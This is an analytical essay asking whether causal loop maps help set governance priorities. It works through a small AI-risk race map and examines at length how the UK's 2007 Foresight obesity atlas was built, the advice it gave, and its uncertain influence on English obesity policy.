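# Causal loop maps of AI risk: do they help set governance priorities?

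## What a causal loop map is and what it is meant to do

A causal loop map, also called a causal loop diagram, shows a problem as variables joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a cause and carries a plus or minus sign, and chains of arrows can close into loops. The diagram contains no quantities. The method comes from system dynamics, a field that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s to simulate how firms, cities and other systems change over time. By the 1970s, modellers in the field were drawing causal loop diagrams to explain their simulations, and many practitioners now use the diagrams without a simulation. Causal loop diagrams are one kind of systems mapping, the wider practice of drawing a problem's causes and their connections.

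The best-known policy example is the Foresight Obesity System Atlas (the atlas), a set of 34 maps that the UK Government Office for Science published in 2007. Similar maps now exist for the risks of AI, and some of the people who made them use them to argue for particular governance measures. A map has to meet a higher standard to support that kind of argument than to explain a problem.

### Variables, arrows and loops

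A variable is anything that can rise or fall on some scale, even if nobody can measure it precisely. *Tackling Obesities*, Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens's account of how they drew the atlas, counts both the energy density of food and the "walkability" of a neighbourhood as variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The arrow's sign, called its polarity, is plus if the two variables move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. The sign depends on how the variables are worded. The arrow from "social rejection of smoking" to quitting is plus, but it becomes minus if the mapmaker renames the first variable "social tolerance for smoking".

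Five variables are enough for a small map of AI risk.

| From | To | Sign | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | Deployment speed | + | Developers under pressure from rivals release sooner |
| Deployment speed | Competition between developers | + | A quick release puts more pressure on rivals |
| Deployment speed | Incidents | + | Hurried releases cause more failures and misuse |
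| Incidents | Public concern | + | People hear about the harm |
| Public concern | Strictness of regulation | + | Voters and the press demand rules |
| Strictness of regulation | Deployment speed | − | Testing and approval take time |
| Competition between developers | Strictness of regulation | − | Governments that fear falling behind relax the rules |

Multiplying the signs around a closed chain gives the type of loop. Competition raises deployment speed and deployment speed raises competition. Two pluses make a plus, so this loop is reinforcing, which means it amplifies any change, whether a speed-up or a slowdown. In a second loop, deployment speed increases incidents, incidents increase public concern, concern increases regulation, and regulation reduces deployment speed. This chain has one minus, so the product is negative and the loop is balancing, which means it counteracts a change.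 In a third loop, deployment speed raises competition, competition weakens regulation, and regulation reduces deployment speed. The two minuses cancel, so this loop is also reinforcing. *How to do (or not to do)…using causal loop diagrams* (Cassidy, Borghi and colleagues, 2022), a guide for health researchers, is therefore wrong to state that all arrows in a reinforcing loop have the same polarity.

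Published causal loop maps of AI risk have much the same structure. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes two reinforcing loops, a domestic race to build AI and a decline in the credibility of international rules. One balancing loop opposes them: visible harm leads to public demand for regulation, and then to regulation. Reddy argues that this loop acts late because harms surface slowly and lobbying weakens the rules.

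The shorthand "moves the same way" misleads when the variable at the arrow's head is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, gives the example of a simplified epidemic in which nobody recovers. A higher infection rate means more sick people, so the arrow is a plus. But when the infection rate falls, the number of sick people keeps rising, only more slowly. Richardson suggests reading such a plus as "adds to". Another option is to read it as meaning that an increase at the tail makes the variable at the head larger than it would otherwise have been.

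An arrow also records a belief, which can rest on very different kinds of support. The map marks the arrow from competition to deployment speed with a single plus sign, which does not show what evidence lies behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that where the first developer to reach a capability takes most of the reward, everyone is under pressure to put speed before testing. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn use a formal economic model, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put players into a short, stylised race, and its central findings, on race position and the opponent's behaviour, come from exploratory analyses. Every treatment kept the rival and the incentive to outpace it, so the experiment does not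 show how players would have behaved with less competition, which is the comparison needed to test the arrow.

### Neighbouring kinds of diagram

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories but does not show which risks cause others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 24 AI risks that lists competitive dynamics and false information as separate entries and shows no causal link between them.

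A fault tree starts from a single unwanted event, such as the theft of a model's weights, and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could produce it. It has no feedback loops, and an engineer who knows how likely the failures are can calculate how likely the event is. In decision analysis, an influence diagram includes a decision, uncertain events and a measure of value, so an analyst can compute the best choice. Some system dynamicists also use the term for a causal loop diagram. An acyclic causal graph joins variables with arrows but forbids loops. Statisticians use it to work out which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect from data.

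The stock-and-flow model, which system dynamics uses for simulation, is the closest type of model to a causal loop map. It has quantities and equations, and a computer can run it forward in time. Vandenbroeck and colleagues summarize the difference by saying that "causal loop models are about levers, system dynamics models are about levels."

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a recent forum post by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a stock-and-flow model of AI capabilities, public harm and regulation. In a miniature version of the model, a capacity feeds its own growth while a limiter grows in response to the gap between the two. The outcome depends on the rate at which the gap converts into growth of the limiter, divided by the rate at which the capacity accelerates. If this ratio is above 1, the capacity levels off. At exactly 1 it grows in a straight line, and below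 1 it grows exponentially. A causal loop map would look the same in all three cases. However, the modellers chose the numbers in the full model partly by their sense of what outcomes are plausible, and they have not yet varied them systematically to see which results hold.

### What the makers claim for a map

Vandenbroeck and colleagues claim that a causal loop map has three general purposes: to make sense of a complex problem, to communicate it, and to support a strategy for intervening in it. The map mostly helps the people who build it or study it closely to make sense of the problem and decide what is relevant. Group model building is a common way to extend that benefit to more people. Participants draw a map or build a model together in a series of facilitated workshops. The map can also communicate the problem to people who did not take part.

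To decide where to intervene, mapmakers look for leverage points, variables where they expect a small change to shift the whole system. Vandenbroeck and colleagues look for them among the "hubs", variables with many arrows in and out. Other analysts calculate each variable's centrality, a score for how well connected it is in the map, and choose the variables with the highest scores. Mapmakers also look for reinforcing loops to break and balancing loops to strengthen.

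A map can explain a problem well and still not help anyone choose a measure. Suppose a ministry has the five-variable map and money for one measure. It could require developers to report incidents, so that the public learns of harm sooner. It could hire more staff for the regulator, so that concern leads to rules faster. Or it could broker an agreement between developers that weakens the effect of competition on deployment speed. The map may help officials understand the problem and explain it to a minister, but it gives them no reason to prefer one measure, since each acts on a loop in the direction the ministry wants. Counting arrows doesn't help either, because the variable with the most arrows, four, is deployment speed, which is what the ministry is trying to change.

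Official guidance fills this gap with questions that do not come from the map. The Government Office for Science's *An introductory systems thinking toolkit for civil servants* (2023) tells officials to ask of each promising area how much influence they have over it, how much other stakeholders care about it, and what those stakeholders are already doing there. These questions are sensible, but an official could ask them about any list of options, whether or not it came from a map.

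The purposes are also in tension. Vandenbroeck and colleagues hold that a map crowded with variables and links confirms how messy a problem is and "highlights the need for broad and diversified policies". An audience that takes this lesson from a map learns to spread its effort, but to choose an intervention it has to leave things out.

### Two views of the maps

Defenders of mapping start from the failures of single-cause thinking. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that most AI governance frameworks treat risks as stable and assume that an intervention acts only where regulators aim it. But a constraint in one place can push risk somewhere with weaker monitoring, and a "low-risk" system can become high-risk because deployment incentives changed, even if the technology stayed the same. A map can record such effects, which a list of risk categories has no place for. *Expert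 Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, cites feedback loops as a reason single interventions often fail. In one of its loops, AI-assisted misinformation weakens public demand for environmental rules, which leads to deregulation that benefits the people who spread the misinformation. This is plausible, but the loop is an illustration and does not establish that any actual policy failed for that reason.

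Critics object that a causal loop map makes everything look relevant. On a well-connected map, almost every variable has a path to almost every other, so an advocate can trace a route from nearly any measure to the outcome. Some of the sharpest critics work within system dynamics. Warren, in *Attacking the Communications Challenge for System Dynamics*, asks whether starting with causal loop diagrams has been a dead end for the field, because policy-makers need to know "what to do, when and how much" and the diagrams don't include amounts. Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, would leave the diagrams to experienced modellers and ban them from teaching. Both still want to model complex systems, but with models that can be run.

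Some of this disagreement is about the size of the map. A critic who objects to a map with a hundred variables might accept one with five. Cassidy and colleagues advise researchers to map the main drivers of one problem, never the feedback in a whole health system, because an overly complex diagram can hide the dynamics that matter.

### Five tests

Whether a map helps people choose is partly an empirical matter, and five questions bring it within reach of evidence.

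1. Does the map rank options? Naming several leverage points is not enough if resources cover only one. Reddy identifies two levers, stronger monitoring capacity and a "focusing event" that shocks governments into acting sooner, without ranking them. A government can pay for monitoring; it can hardly schedule a shock.

2. Would another competent group get the same ranking? Warren maintains that no two groups set to diagnose the same problem will reliably draw the same diagram, and so they are unlikely to reach comparable recommendations. Warren offers this as common knowledge in the field and reports no trial of it. The method of collection does seem to matter: Cassidy and colleagues cite a comparison in which individual interviews produced more variables and links, while group workshops produced more feedback loops.

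3. Does the ranking predict effects? Vandenbroeck and colleagues say plainly that a causal loop model is not a predictive model, which might seem to make the question unfair. But anyone who calls a variable a leverage point is predicting that effort there will achieve more than the same effort elsewhere. The civil service toolkit has officials write the prediction out, in an "if-then-because" form that someone could later check.

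4. Did a decision change? A map may arrive after officials have made up their minds, and then serve to justify the choice. To credit the map, an evaluator needs some idea of what the same people would have chosen without it. Participants' satisfaction with a workshop doesn't supply that.

5. Did the resulting agenda have owners, budgets and trade-offs? Somebody has to be responsible for each action and have the money for it, and the agenda should state what will get less attention as a result.

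An agenda that fails on these points is diffuse, meaning that its list of actions is so broad that it has no ranking, named owners or stated trade-offs. Length alone does not make an agenda diffuse. Saeri and colleagues started from a long list and asked 272 experts, over three rounds of anonymous rating and revision, how severe each of the 24 risks was and who should deal with it. The experts put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their severity ranking was less decisive at the top, where dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied at 3.49 on a five-point scale. It also ranks risks rather than actions, so a ministry that accepted every figure would still not know whether to spend its next million pounds on incident reporting or on the regulator's staff.

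## How the 2007 obesity atlas was built and what it advised

The atlas came out of a project, run from 2005 to 2007, on how Britain could respond to obesity over the next 40 years. Foresight, a programme in the Government Office for Science that looks at long-term problems, ran the project and hired WS, a Brussels firm, where Vandenbroeck and colleagues did the mapping. They wanted to help people understand how the causes of obesity fit together, and to contribute to a tool that policy-makers could use to generate, define and test responses. Because the second aim involves choosing between responses, the atlas should be judged by the higher standard.

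### Four workshops and an engine

WS held four workshops, mostly with academic experts, and revised the diagram between workshops. Some policy-makers and people from business and civil society also took part.

At the first workshop, the participants chose energy balance, the difference between the energy people take in and the energy they use, as the "nodal variable" that the map would explain. They then looked for metaphors that fitted obesity and tried some standard feedback patterns, such as the "tragedy of the commons". They arrived at a story of overshoot, in which people who are short of energy develop ways of accumulating it and keep accumulating after the shortage has ended.

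WS turned this story into a small group of loops, the "engine", and put it at the centre of the map:

- A balancing loop represents hunger. When available energy falls, the physical need for energy rises, people make more effort to acquire or save energy, and available energy recovers.
- A reinforcing loop represents what the makers call "lock-in". The effort to acquire energy builds up habits, technologies and institutions for acquiring it, and these encourage more effort. The loop can run even when nobody is hungry.
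- A second balancing loop represents conscious control. When food is plentiful and physical need is low, people ought to control their intake more deliberately, which weakens the lock-in and reduces the effort. The chain has three minus signs (control to effort, energy to need, and need to control), so it balances.

Vandenbroeck and colleagues leave open which of these loops dominates the others, and under what circumstances, though much of the policy question depends on this. If lock-in easily overpowers conscious control, then advice to eat less will achieve little, and money should go to changing the food supply or the streets. They suggest acting on the hunger loop, the lock-in, conscious control "or all of this".

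### From 55 variables to 108

WS then added everything that might drive the engine. The team listed about 150 causal links from the scientific reviews that Foresight had commissioned. At the second workshop, experts judged the direction, strength and certainty of these links and picked about 25 as the most important. At the third, WS showed the experts a draft list of 55 variables and asked what was missing. They proposed another 42, but also worried that the map might become too complex for analysis and decision-making. At the fourth workshop, a small group of physiologists reworked the biological part, adding some variables and removing others.

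The finished map has 108 variables and 304 links. Vandenbroeck and colleagues sort the variables into seven thematic clusters: physiology, individual physical activity, the physical activity environment, individual psychology, social psychology, food consumption and food production. Food production, for example, includes the pressure on companies for growth and profit, the cost of ingredients and the market price of food. The atlas shows the map repeatedly with different parts highlighted, such as a single cluster or the links between two clusters. Vandenbroeck and colleagues count 34 maps, although the numbering runs from 0 to 34.

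The map's size is weaker evidence of obesity's complexity than its makers suggest, because it depends partly on how they built the map. Specialists asked what is missing from a diagram will usually think of something. The size of each cluster also depends on how much research exists. Vandenbroeck and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it is most obvious when comparing the food clusters with the activity clusters. The map shows media consumption as the only influence on how much society values food, which they think is unlikely to be true.

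The makers deliberately limited the map to the United Kingdom and left out the effects of obesity on health and health care. They also left out all existing and planned policies, because they did not want to narrow the range of policies that people would consider. As a result, an official could not see from the map where government was already acting, and so could not judge where additional money would add most. The map also has no loop in which rising obesity provokes a government response, whereas Reddy's account of AI governance has regulation inside a balancing loop. Time delays are missing because the makers could not fit them in, though they thought that any later edition would need them.

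Vandenbroeck and colleagues include a glossary in the atlas and warn that its definitions are only clarifications, not shared scientific definitions. Some are loose, such as "weakness of social fabric" for "individualism". The entry for the dominance of sedentary employment repeats the entry for peer pressure word for word, apparently by mistake.

### From arrows to leverage points

To get from the map to advice, Vandenbroeck and colleagues looked first for hubs, reasoning that such well-connected variables pick up changes from many places and pass them on. (Whether a count of arrows can show this is a question about the logic of the diagrams in general.) They gave special weight to hubs with a direct or nearly direct link to the engine, and chose four of these as "key variables", one from each broad area of the map:

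- the level of physical activity;
- the force of dietary habits, which keeps people from adopting healthier ones;
- primary appetite control, the brain's automatic response to signals from the digestive system;
- psychological ambivalence, the conflict between what people want to eat and what they need to eat to stay healthy.

The next step was to identify what drives the key variables. Of the map's 108 variables, 40 feed directly into them and 84 reach them within two steps. An advocate for almost any measure against obesity could therefore point to a short path from that measure to a key variable.

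The makers knew they needed other criteria and named two. The first was feasibility. Governments have no obvious way to raise self-esteem, which feeds into psychological ambivalence, but they can reduce people's exposure to food by, for example, taking vending machines out of schools. The second was the strength of each link, which the map did not yet show.

### The weighting exercise

To estimate the strength of the links, WS sent experts a questionnaire asking them to rate those in their own field. The scale ran from 0 to 5, where 5 meant a small change in the first variable leads to a large change in the second. If nobody had enough information to judge a link, it stayed grey on the map. The questionnaire also asked whether each link varied with gender, age, ethnicity or social class, but the answers were too patchy to use. The atlas does include a separate map for children, but its makers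 offer it only as a hypothetical example.

Only a small group of experts took part, and Vandenbroeck and colleagues call the evidence behind the ratings relatively poor. Even so, the weighted map splits ratings above 2.9 into four bands, each about half a point wide, and counts everything from 0 to 2.9 as "low to none". With so few experts, one person's change of mind could move a link from "medium" to "high".

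The experts gave high ratings to links all over the map, with no cluster standing out. Many of the links leading into the four key variables were strong, which the makers took as confirmation that they had chosen well. But few of the links between the engine and the variables around it were strong, and the links from the key variables were no exception. As a result, no unbroken chain of strong links ran from the social context to the engine. This is awkward for the method, because the makers had chosen the key variables as "sensitive conduits of change" into the engine, and the ratings suggest that their links to it are mostly weak.

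The project's main report, Butland, Jebb and colleagues' *Project Report* (2007), takes the missing chains as further evidence that obesity has no single solution. That is a fair reading, and the report's review of past interventions also supports it. But the ratings are equally compatible with many weak effects adding up to a large one or to very little. Some chains might also seem missing only because nobody could rate one of their links. A government would need to know which of these possibilities is true before it paid for a broad programme.

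### Nine starting points

Vandenbroeck and colleagues then combined the ratings with the variables one or two steps from the key variables and suggested nine starting points for policy.

| Aim | Suggested starting points |
|---|---|
| Increase physical activity | Make neighbourhoods more walkable; reduce the dominance of sedentary employment; reduce the dominance of motorised transport; improve access to opportunities for exercise |
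| Reduce psychological ambivalence | Make health messages seem less inconsistent; make health part of how society values food |
| Reduce the force of dietary habits | Decrease portion sizes |
| Weaken the lock-in directly | Increase satiety and appetite control; improve mothers' body composition and the quality and quantity of breastfeeding |

The reduction from 84 to nine came from the experts' ratings rather than from the map's arrows. The makers call the suggestions preliminary, and do not rank them, estimate their costs or say who should carry them out. An employment minister who accepted the second suggestion would still have to work out how to make a country's jobs less sedentary. The list also omits food prices, although on the map lower prices directly strengthen the lock-in.

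The makers drew separate maps of five more leverage points, again because of their many arrows: education, the tendency to graze (snack through the day), purchasing power, stress and mothers' body composition. They warn here, more plainly than anywhere else, that the analysis cannot show the size of an effect, so the change from acting on one of these variables "could be either very large or minimal". They note that no extra leverage point emerged for physical activity, and attribute this partly to the limited research on it.

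Purchasing power is a further problem because even the direction of its effect is unclear. It affects dietary habits by several routes, including the quality, portion size and palatability of food, and some of these strengthen unhealthy habits while others weaken them. Richer people also drive more, which reduces their activity, but have better access to recreation, which increases it. Vandenbroeck and colleagues call the effect on dietary habits ambiguous and advise care. Butland and colleagues' table of intervention points for policy-makers lists "Increasing purchasing power" without that warning.

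Two other variables have similar problems, which the makers do not mention. Vandenbroeck and colleagues describe the link from stress to psychological ambivalence as negative in one passage and positive in another. This may be a mistake, but the two versions lead to opposite advice. If the link is positive, reducing stress also reduces ambivalence and helps people control what they eat, whereas if it is negative, reducing stress makes ambivalence worse. The other variable is food literacy, the ability to judge the nutritional quality of food. On the map it increases ambivalence, because people who learn more about nutrition still want the same food, and ambivalence weakens conscious control. Yet when the makers apply the map to possible futures, they treat high food literacy as strengthening conscious control. Ambivalence can also make people want to resolve the conflict, which may explain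 the difference, but the signs alone do not show which effect is stronger.

### What the main report advised

Butland, Jebb and colleagues say that recommending specific policies is beyond the scope of their report. They offer five principles instead: a system-wide approach, a higher priority for prevention, engaging people inside and outside government, long-term interventions, and continuous evaluation. They add a checklist of 14 questions for judging a strategy. Several favor broad strategies, such as whether the strategy influences a broad set of factors, works at every level from the national to the individual, and involves a broad range of stakeholders. Others cover clear leadership, sufficient resources, and the balance between cost-effectiveness and achievability. None is about which measure should come first, so a government could answer yes to all 14 with a very long list of actions.

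Vandenbroeck and colleagues say that some variables may have more impact than others, and that a government can tackle a subsystem such as physical activity separately as long as it pays attention to the connections with the rest of the system. But they also say that concentrating on one loop is unlikely to succeed and that only a concerted effort across the system will make a lasting difference.

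### The scenarios and the policy workshop

The project did rank some policies, using a different method. Foresight had developed four scenarios for Britain up to 2050, which differ in whether people's values are individualistic or community-minded, and in whether society prepares for long-term problems or reacts as they arise. For each scenario, the mapmakers set certain variables on the map high or low. In the individualistic society that plans ahead, for example, the demand for health is high and portion sizes are small. They then traced the consequences towards the engine, but found that the net effect on obesity "can't be read from this causal loop model".

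They needed people's judgement for that. *Qualitative Modelling of Policy Options* (Chipperfield, O'Brien and colleagues, 2007) describes a workshop at which experts estimated how obesity would develop in each scenario without further government action. They expected it to keep rising in all four, most slowly in the community-minded society that plans ahead. The experts then considered 17 policies and rated their impact in each scenario as high, medium, low, neutral or negative. The project team had narrowed an initial 56 policies, drawn from the scenarios, desk research and the map, to these 17. It chose them to cover a wide range of approaches, not because it thought they were the best. Some were too general to place on the map, and the atlas shows only 11.

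According to Butland and colleagues, intervention in early life had the highest average impact across the scenarios. The rest of the top five were a more walkable and cyclable environment, targeted help for people at higher risk, controls on the availability of unhealthy food, and greater employer responsibility for workers' health. No policy had a high impact in every scenario.

This ranking is the closest the project came to setting priorities, and it was based on experts' opinions about imagined futures. Vandenbroeck and colleagues also sorted the same 17 policies on a "ladder" by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, which orders types of intervention by how much they can change a system, and got a conflicting result. They put walkability on the least effective rung and the search for a "magic pill" against obesity on the most effective, together with other attempts to change how people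 think about the problem. The workshop's participants thought the search for a pill could even increase obesity in some circumstances, by undermining the importance of healthy living. The map offers no way to decide between the two rankings.

### The separate quantitative model

The project's best-known numbers come from a different source, *Modelling Future Trends in Obesity and the Impact on Health*, in which McPherson, Marsh and Brown (2007) forecast the spread of obesity to 2050. They had planned to simulate how obesity would respond to changes in its main causes, which could have quantified at least part of the map. They dropped the plan because the early mapping work had convinced them that the causes were too complex to model reliably, and because 12 years of data from the Health Survey for England showed trends steady enough to project without considering causes.

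The method starts with body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. McPherson and colleagues divided the population into BMI groups and fitted a smooth curve to each group's share over time:

share of group K at time t = [1 + tanh(a_K + b_K t)] / Σ_j [1 + tanh(a_j + b_j t)]

The tanh function keeps each share between 0 and 100%, and dividing by the sum over all the groups makes the shares add up to 100%. The only inputs are time and the fitted numbers a and b, so the formula doesn't use food prices, exercise or the other variables on the map. A second program simulates individuals as they age, keeping each person at the same rank in the BMI distribution for their age and sex. It estimates their illnesses and the costs to the National Health Service (NHS).

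This work produced the forecast that 60% of men and 50% of women in Britain could be obese by 2050. Butland and colleagues also report that if the average adult's BMI fell by four units, which experts considered very ambitious, the annual cost of obesity to the NHS would still rise from about £1 billion to about £2.5 billion by 2050. But the model assumes the fall in BMI and does not specify what would cause it. The map shows possible causes but does not quantify them, so the project had no calculation of how making a town more walkable would change the number of obese people.

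People who discuss the influence of "Foresight" on policy often mean all of this work together. The government's *One-Year Review* (2008) credits the quantitative analysis with showing the scale of the problem, and it credits the qualitative work, which included the map and the scenarios, with identifying promising areas for action. The forecast that most British men might be obese by 2050 contains nothing from the atlas, so a minister who acted because of that forecast was not responding to the atlas.

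## What the atlas changed in English obesity policy

In January 2008, three months after Foresight published its report, the government launched *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, a strategy to reduce obesity in England. Ministers put an extra £372 million into it for 2008 to 2011. They also set a target of returning the proportion of children who were overweight or obese to its 2000 level by 2020. The case that Foresight changed policy rests mostly on this strategy and is made most fully in the *One-Year Review*, which Foresight's own staff compiled.

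### From the workshop to the strategy

The Department of Health and the Department for Children, Schools and Families led a Cross-Government Obesity Unit, which developed the strategy. Two new ministerial committees dealt with obesity and child health, and a group of senior officials from the relevant departments oversaw delivery. Foresight had called for this kind of coordination.

According to the *One-Year Review*, the government also adopted the five types of policy that had done best across Foresight's scenarios. Each of the strategy's five themes closely matches one of the experts' top five.

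| Highest-rated policies at Foresight's workshop | Themes of the 2008 strategy |
|---|---|
| Intervention in early life | Healthy growth and healthy weight in children |
| A more walkable and cyclable environment | Building physical activity into people's lives |
| Controls on the availability of unhealthy food | Promoting healthier food choices |
| Greater employer responsibility for health | Incentives for better health, partly through employers |
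| Targeted help for people at higher risk | Personalised advice and support |

This is good evidence that Foresight shaped the outline of the strategy, but weaker evidence that the atlas did, because the ranking came from the experts' ratings rather than the map's arrows.

The food theme was also somewhat weaker in the strategy. The experts had rated controls on availability, whereas the strategy's main measures were a code of good practice for the food industry and a review of existing limits on advertising to children.

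The atlas's suggestion to reduce the dominance of sedentary employment seems not to have reached the Department for Work and Pensions. In its contribution to the review, the department wrote that Foresight "did not specifically address the issue for work and the workplace" and that the literature did not make clear whether work itself promotes obesity. An official could have found the suggestion in the atlas, but nobody had given the department the job of acting on it.

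### Where people used the map itself

The clearest uses of the map were in research. Britain's research councils, the public bodies that fund most academic science, listed their interests under each of the map's seven clusters. Each cluster had at least two councils listed under it. The Arts and Humanities Research Council appears under food consumption and individual physical activity, partly because art, media and design could help tackle obesity. The Economic and Social Research Council reported that the map had helped it identify and categorise the relevant social science. A list like this helps funders find partners and notice subjects they have missed, but it doesn't help them decide which cluster should get the next grant.

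A new research unit on obesity at the University of Oxford grew out of its fellows' work for Foresight. Its researchers looked for the map's variables in historical records and tried to express the links between them mathematically. They also used the map to develop a tool for predicting which children were most likely to become overweight, and first tested it on data from a national sample of seven-year-olds. Doctors can use such a tool to decide which children to monitor, but it doesn't show which policies the government should fund.

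The National Obesity Observatory, which collected data and evidence for policy-makers, had the most ambitious plans. In 2008 it intended to use its own version of the map to rank the causes of obesity by priority and advise on which policies to choose. Two years later it told Foresight, for the *Mid-Term Review* covering the period to September 2010, that the map had helped it choose which subjects to cover and how to organise its data and evidence. Its account does not mention ranking the causes.

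Ofcom, which regulates television advertising, found the map useful for explaining obesity to visitors, many of them policy-makers from abroad. It used the map to show them the many factors at work and "the limited (though not insignificant) impact of the media". But an arrow with a plus sign cannot show that an effect is limited. Ofcom's own earlier research had concluded that television advertisements directly influence which foods children prefer, but only modestly, and that their indirect influence might be greater. The map showed advertising as one small item among a hundred others, and a visitor could easily have taken that as evidence that its effect was small.

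### How much the two reviews can prove

Foresight's staff invited organisations to summarise how they had used the report, and built most of the *One-Year Review* from the replies. Organisations that had ignored the report had little reason to reply. The staff were also responsible for encouraging the activities they were recording, and they acknowledge that some of these initiatives had developed separately.

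The timing of some measures also makes it hard to credit them to Foresight. The review lists restrictions on advertising unhealthy food to children among the strategy's key achievements, but Ofcom had decided on them in November 2006 and begun to phase them in by March 2007, months before Foresight reported. The Food and Drink Federation, which represents manufacturers, said it was hard to separate what its members did before the report from what they did after it.

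The *Mid-Term Review* is based on a questionnaire sent to people and organisations that had been involved with the project. They rated the report's usefulness in their work since 2007 at an average of 8.4 out of 10, and gave averages of 6.5 for both further impact since the first review and expected future impact. Only 21 or 22 people answered each question. Many of their comments praised the project, and one called it a landmark in shaping public policy. The reviewers concede that such quotations "do not point towards specific policies or initiatives", and present them as signs of a wider change in thinking.

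That change may well have been real. But the questionnaire had no question about what people would have done without the report, so the replies cannot show that the report changed any decision. They are even weaker evidence about the map alone, since respondents were scoring the whole project.

### What people close to the project said later

Susan Jebb, a nutrition scientist, advised Foresight on the project and then chaired the expert group that advised the government on its obesity strategy. In *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report*, Jebb (2017) credits the map with "a far more balanced perspective" on the roles of the individual and the environment. She says it helped people recognise that some are biologically more prone to gain weight and that surroundings shape what look like personal choices. She also says people sometimes derided the map for its complexity.

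Yet Jebb calls the economic model, developed from the simulation that Foresight used to estimate illness and costs, "perhaps the most tangible impact of the project". Public Health England and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on treatment and prevention, both used later versions, increasingly to judge whether interventions were worth their cost. Jebb observes that scientists and policy-makers still tended to focus on single initiatives. The successes Jebb lists are also mostly single initiatives, including food standards in schools, investment in cycling and a levy on sugary soft drinks. If a government can make progress one measure at a time, its failure to think in systems may matter less than Jebb suggests.

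In *Tackling Obesities: 10 years on* (2017), Savona, Rutter and Cummins also describe the report as highly influential and still gaining readers, with 60% of its citations coming in the previous four years. They are more critical of policy, which they find continued to show "lifestyle drift", a tendency to start from the social causes of a problem and end up trying to change individuals' behaviour. Cheap unhealthy food and its marketing had changed little. They also say that researchers had mostly used systems thinking to describe public health problems, and had yet to apply it consistently in interventions or evaluations.

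Savona, Rutter and Cummins want more systems research, but they also note that "we already have considerable knowledge that has not been implemented". If they are right, English policy needed to act on existing knowledge more than it needed a better account of the causes of obesity.

The anthropologist Stanley Ulijaszek, who directed the Oxford unit, examined how the mapping changed people's thinking. *With the benefit of Foresight* (Ulijaszek, 2015) describes the mapping as part of the Labour government's effort to produce "joined-up" policy by bringing very different groups together. Obesity joined inequality and climate change on the list of complex problems that had defied solution. Ulijaszek calls Foresight's view of complexity "romantic", meaning that the parts, however tangled, can be put in order when viewed from a higher level. This idea suits a government that wants its departments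 to see themselves as parts of one system, but it does not settle which department should act first.

These observers all had reasons to think well of the project. Harry Rutter, for instance, had answered the mid-term questionnaire on behalf of the National Obesity Observatory. Their doubts about the project's effect on policy are therefore more convincing than their praise.

### What the strategies proposed

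Theis and White's *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* (2021) provides a check that does not depend on anyone's memory. They identified 689 separate policies in the 14 government strategies between 1992 and 2020 that dealt wholly or partly with obesity in England. One researcher coded every policy and a second checked a tenth of them. They recorded, among other things, whether each policy named someone responsible, gave a time frame, stated a cost or budget, and included a plan for monitoring or evaluation.

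Three strategies came out shortly before Foresight reported: *Choosing Health* in November 2004, and *Choosing a Better Diet* and *Choosing Activity* in March 2005. The table compares Theis and White's combined count for these three with their counts for the 2008 strategy and the two that the next government published in 2010 and 2011. It leaves out *Food Matters*, a July 2008 food strategy with only nine obesity policies.

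| | Three strategies, 2004–05 | *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, 2008 | Two strategies, 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 313 | 72 | 106 |
| Not specific to diet or activity | 42% | 47% | 59% |
| Names a responsible agent | 99% | 21% | 71% |
| Gives a time frame | 77% | 26% | 25% |
| States a cost or budget | 7% | 18% | 8% |
| Has a monitoring or evaluation plan | 31% | 22% | 12% |
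| Restricts choice | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The criticism that such agendas are diffuse fits the 2008 strategy well on ownership. It named a responsible agent for only 15 of its 72 policies, while the earlier strategies named one for 311 of 313. Time frames also became much rarer. The committees and the obesity unit may have made up for some of this, since people in government can know who is responsible for a policy even when the document doesn't say. But outsiders would have found it harder to hold anyone to account in 2008 than in 2005.

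Other figures suggest the opposite. The 2008 strategy was shorter than any of the three earlier ones, and a larger share of its policies had a cost or budget attached. It also set one clear priority, which was to start with children. Theis and White did not code whether strategies ranked their policies or stated trade-offs, so their figures can't settle those parts of the charge.

The share of policies not specific to diet or activity is a poor measure of vagueness, because Theis and White include policies that address both, such as a programme to improve school meals and exercise together. A government persuaded by the atlas might propose more of these policies and describe them precisely. The rise in the share from 42% to 47% is also small, and two of the three earlier documents were specifically about diet or activity.

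Restrictions on choice, such as limits on promoting unhealthy food, were rare before the map (nine of the 313 earlier policies) and stayed rare after it (one of the 72). This supports the complaint about lifestyle drift, but another of Theis and White's measures, which sorts policies by how much they demand of individuals, complicates it. Leaflets and campaigns demand the most, because they work only if people notice them, understand them and have the means to act. Rules that change what is on offer demand the least. Measures such as healthier canteen food or streets designed for walking fall in between, because they alter people's surroundings but still leave them a choice to make.

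Among the policies they could sort this way, the share relying on information alone fell from 50% in 2004–05 to 36% in 2008, while the middle group grew from 38% to 58%. Jebb describes this kind of shift towards the environment. But the 2008 figures are based on only 33 policies from that year's strategy, and the shift did not last. In 2010–11 the information-only share was back to 48% and the middle group had shrunk to 36%.

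The table does not measure the map's effect, because the choice of baseline alone can change the result. The two strategies that Theis and White found from 1999 named a responsible agent for 10 of their 42 policies (24%), close to the 21% of 2008, so ownership hardly changed between those years. The strategies of 2004–05 are the unusual ones, and two of them were action plans, which one would expect to list who does what.

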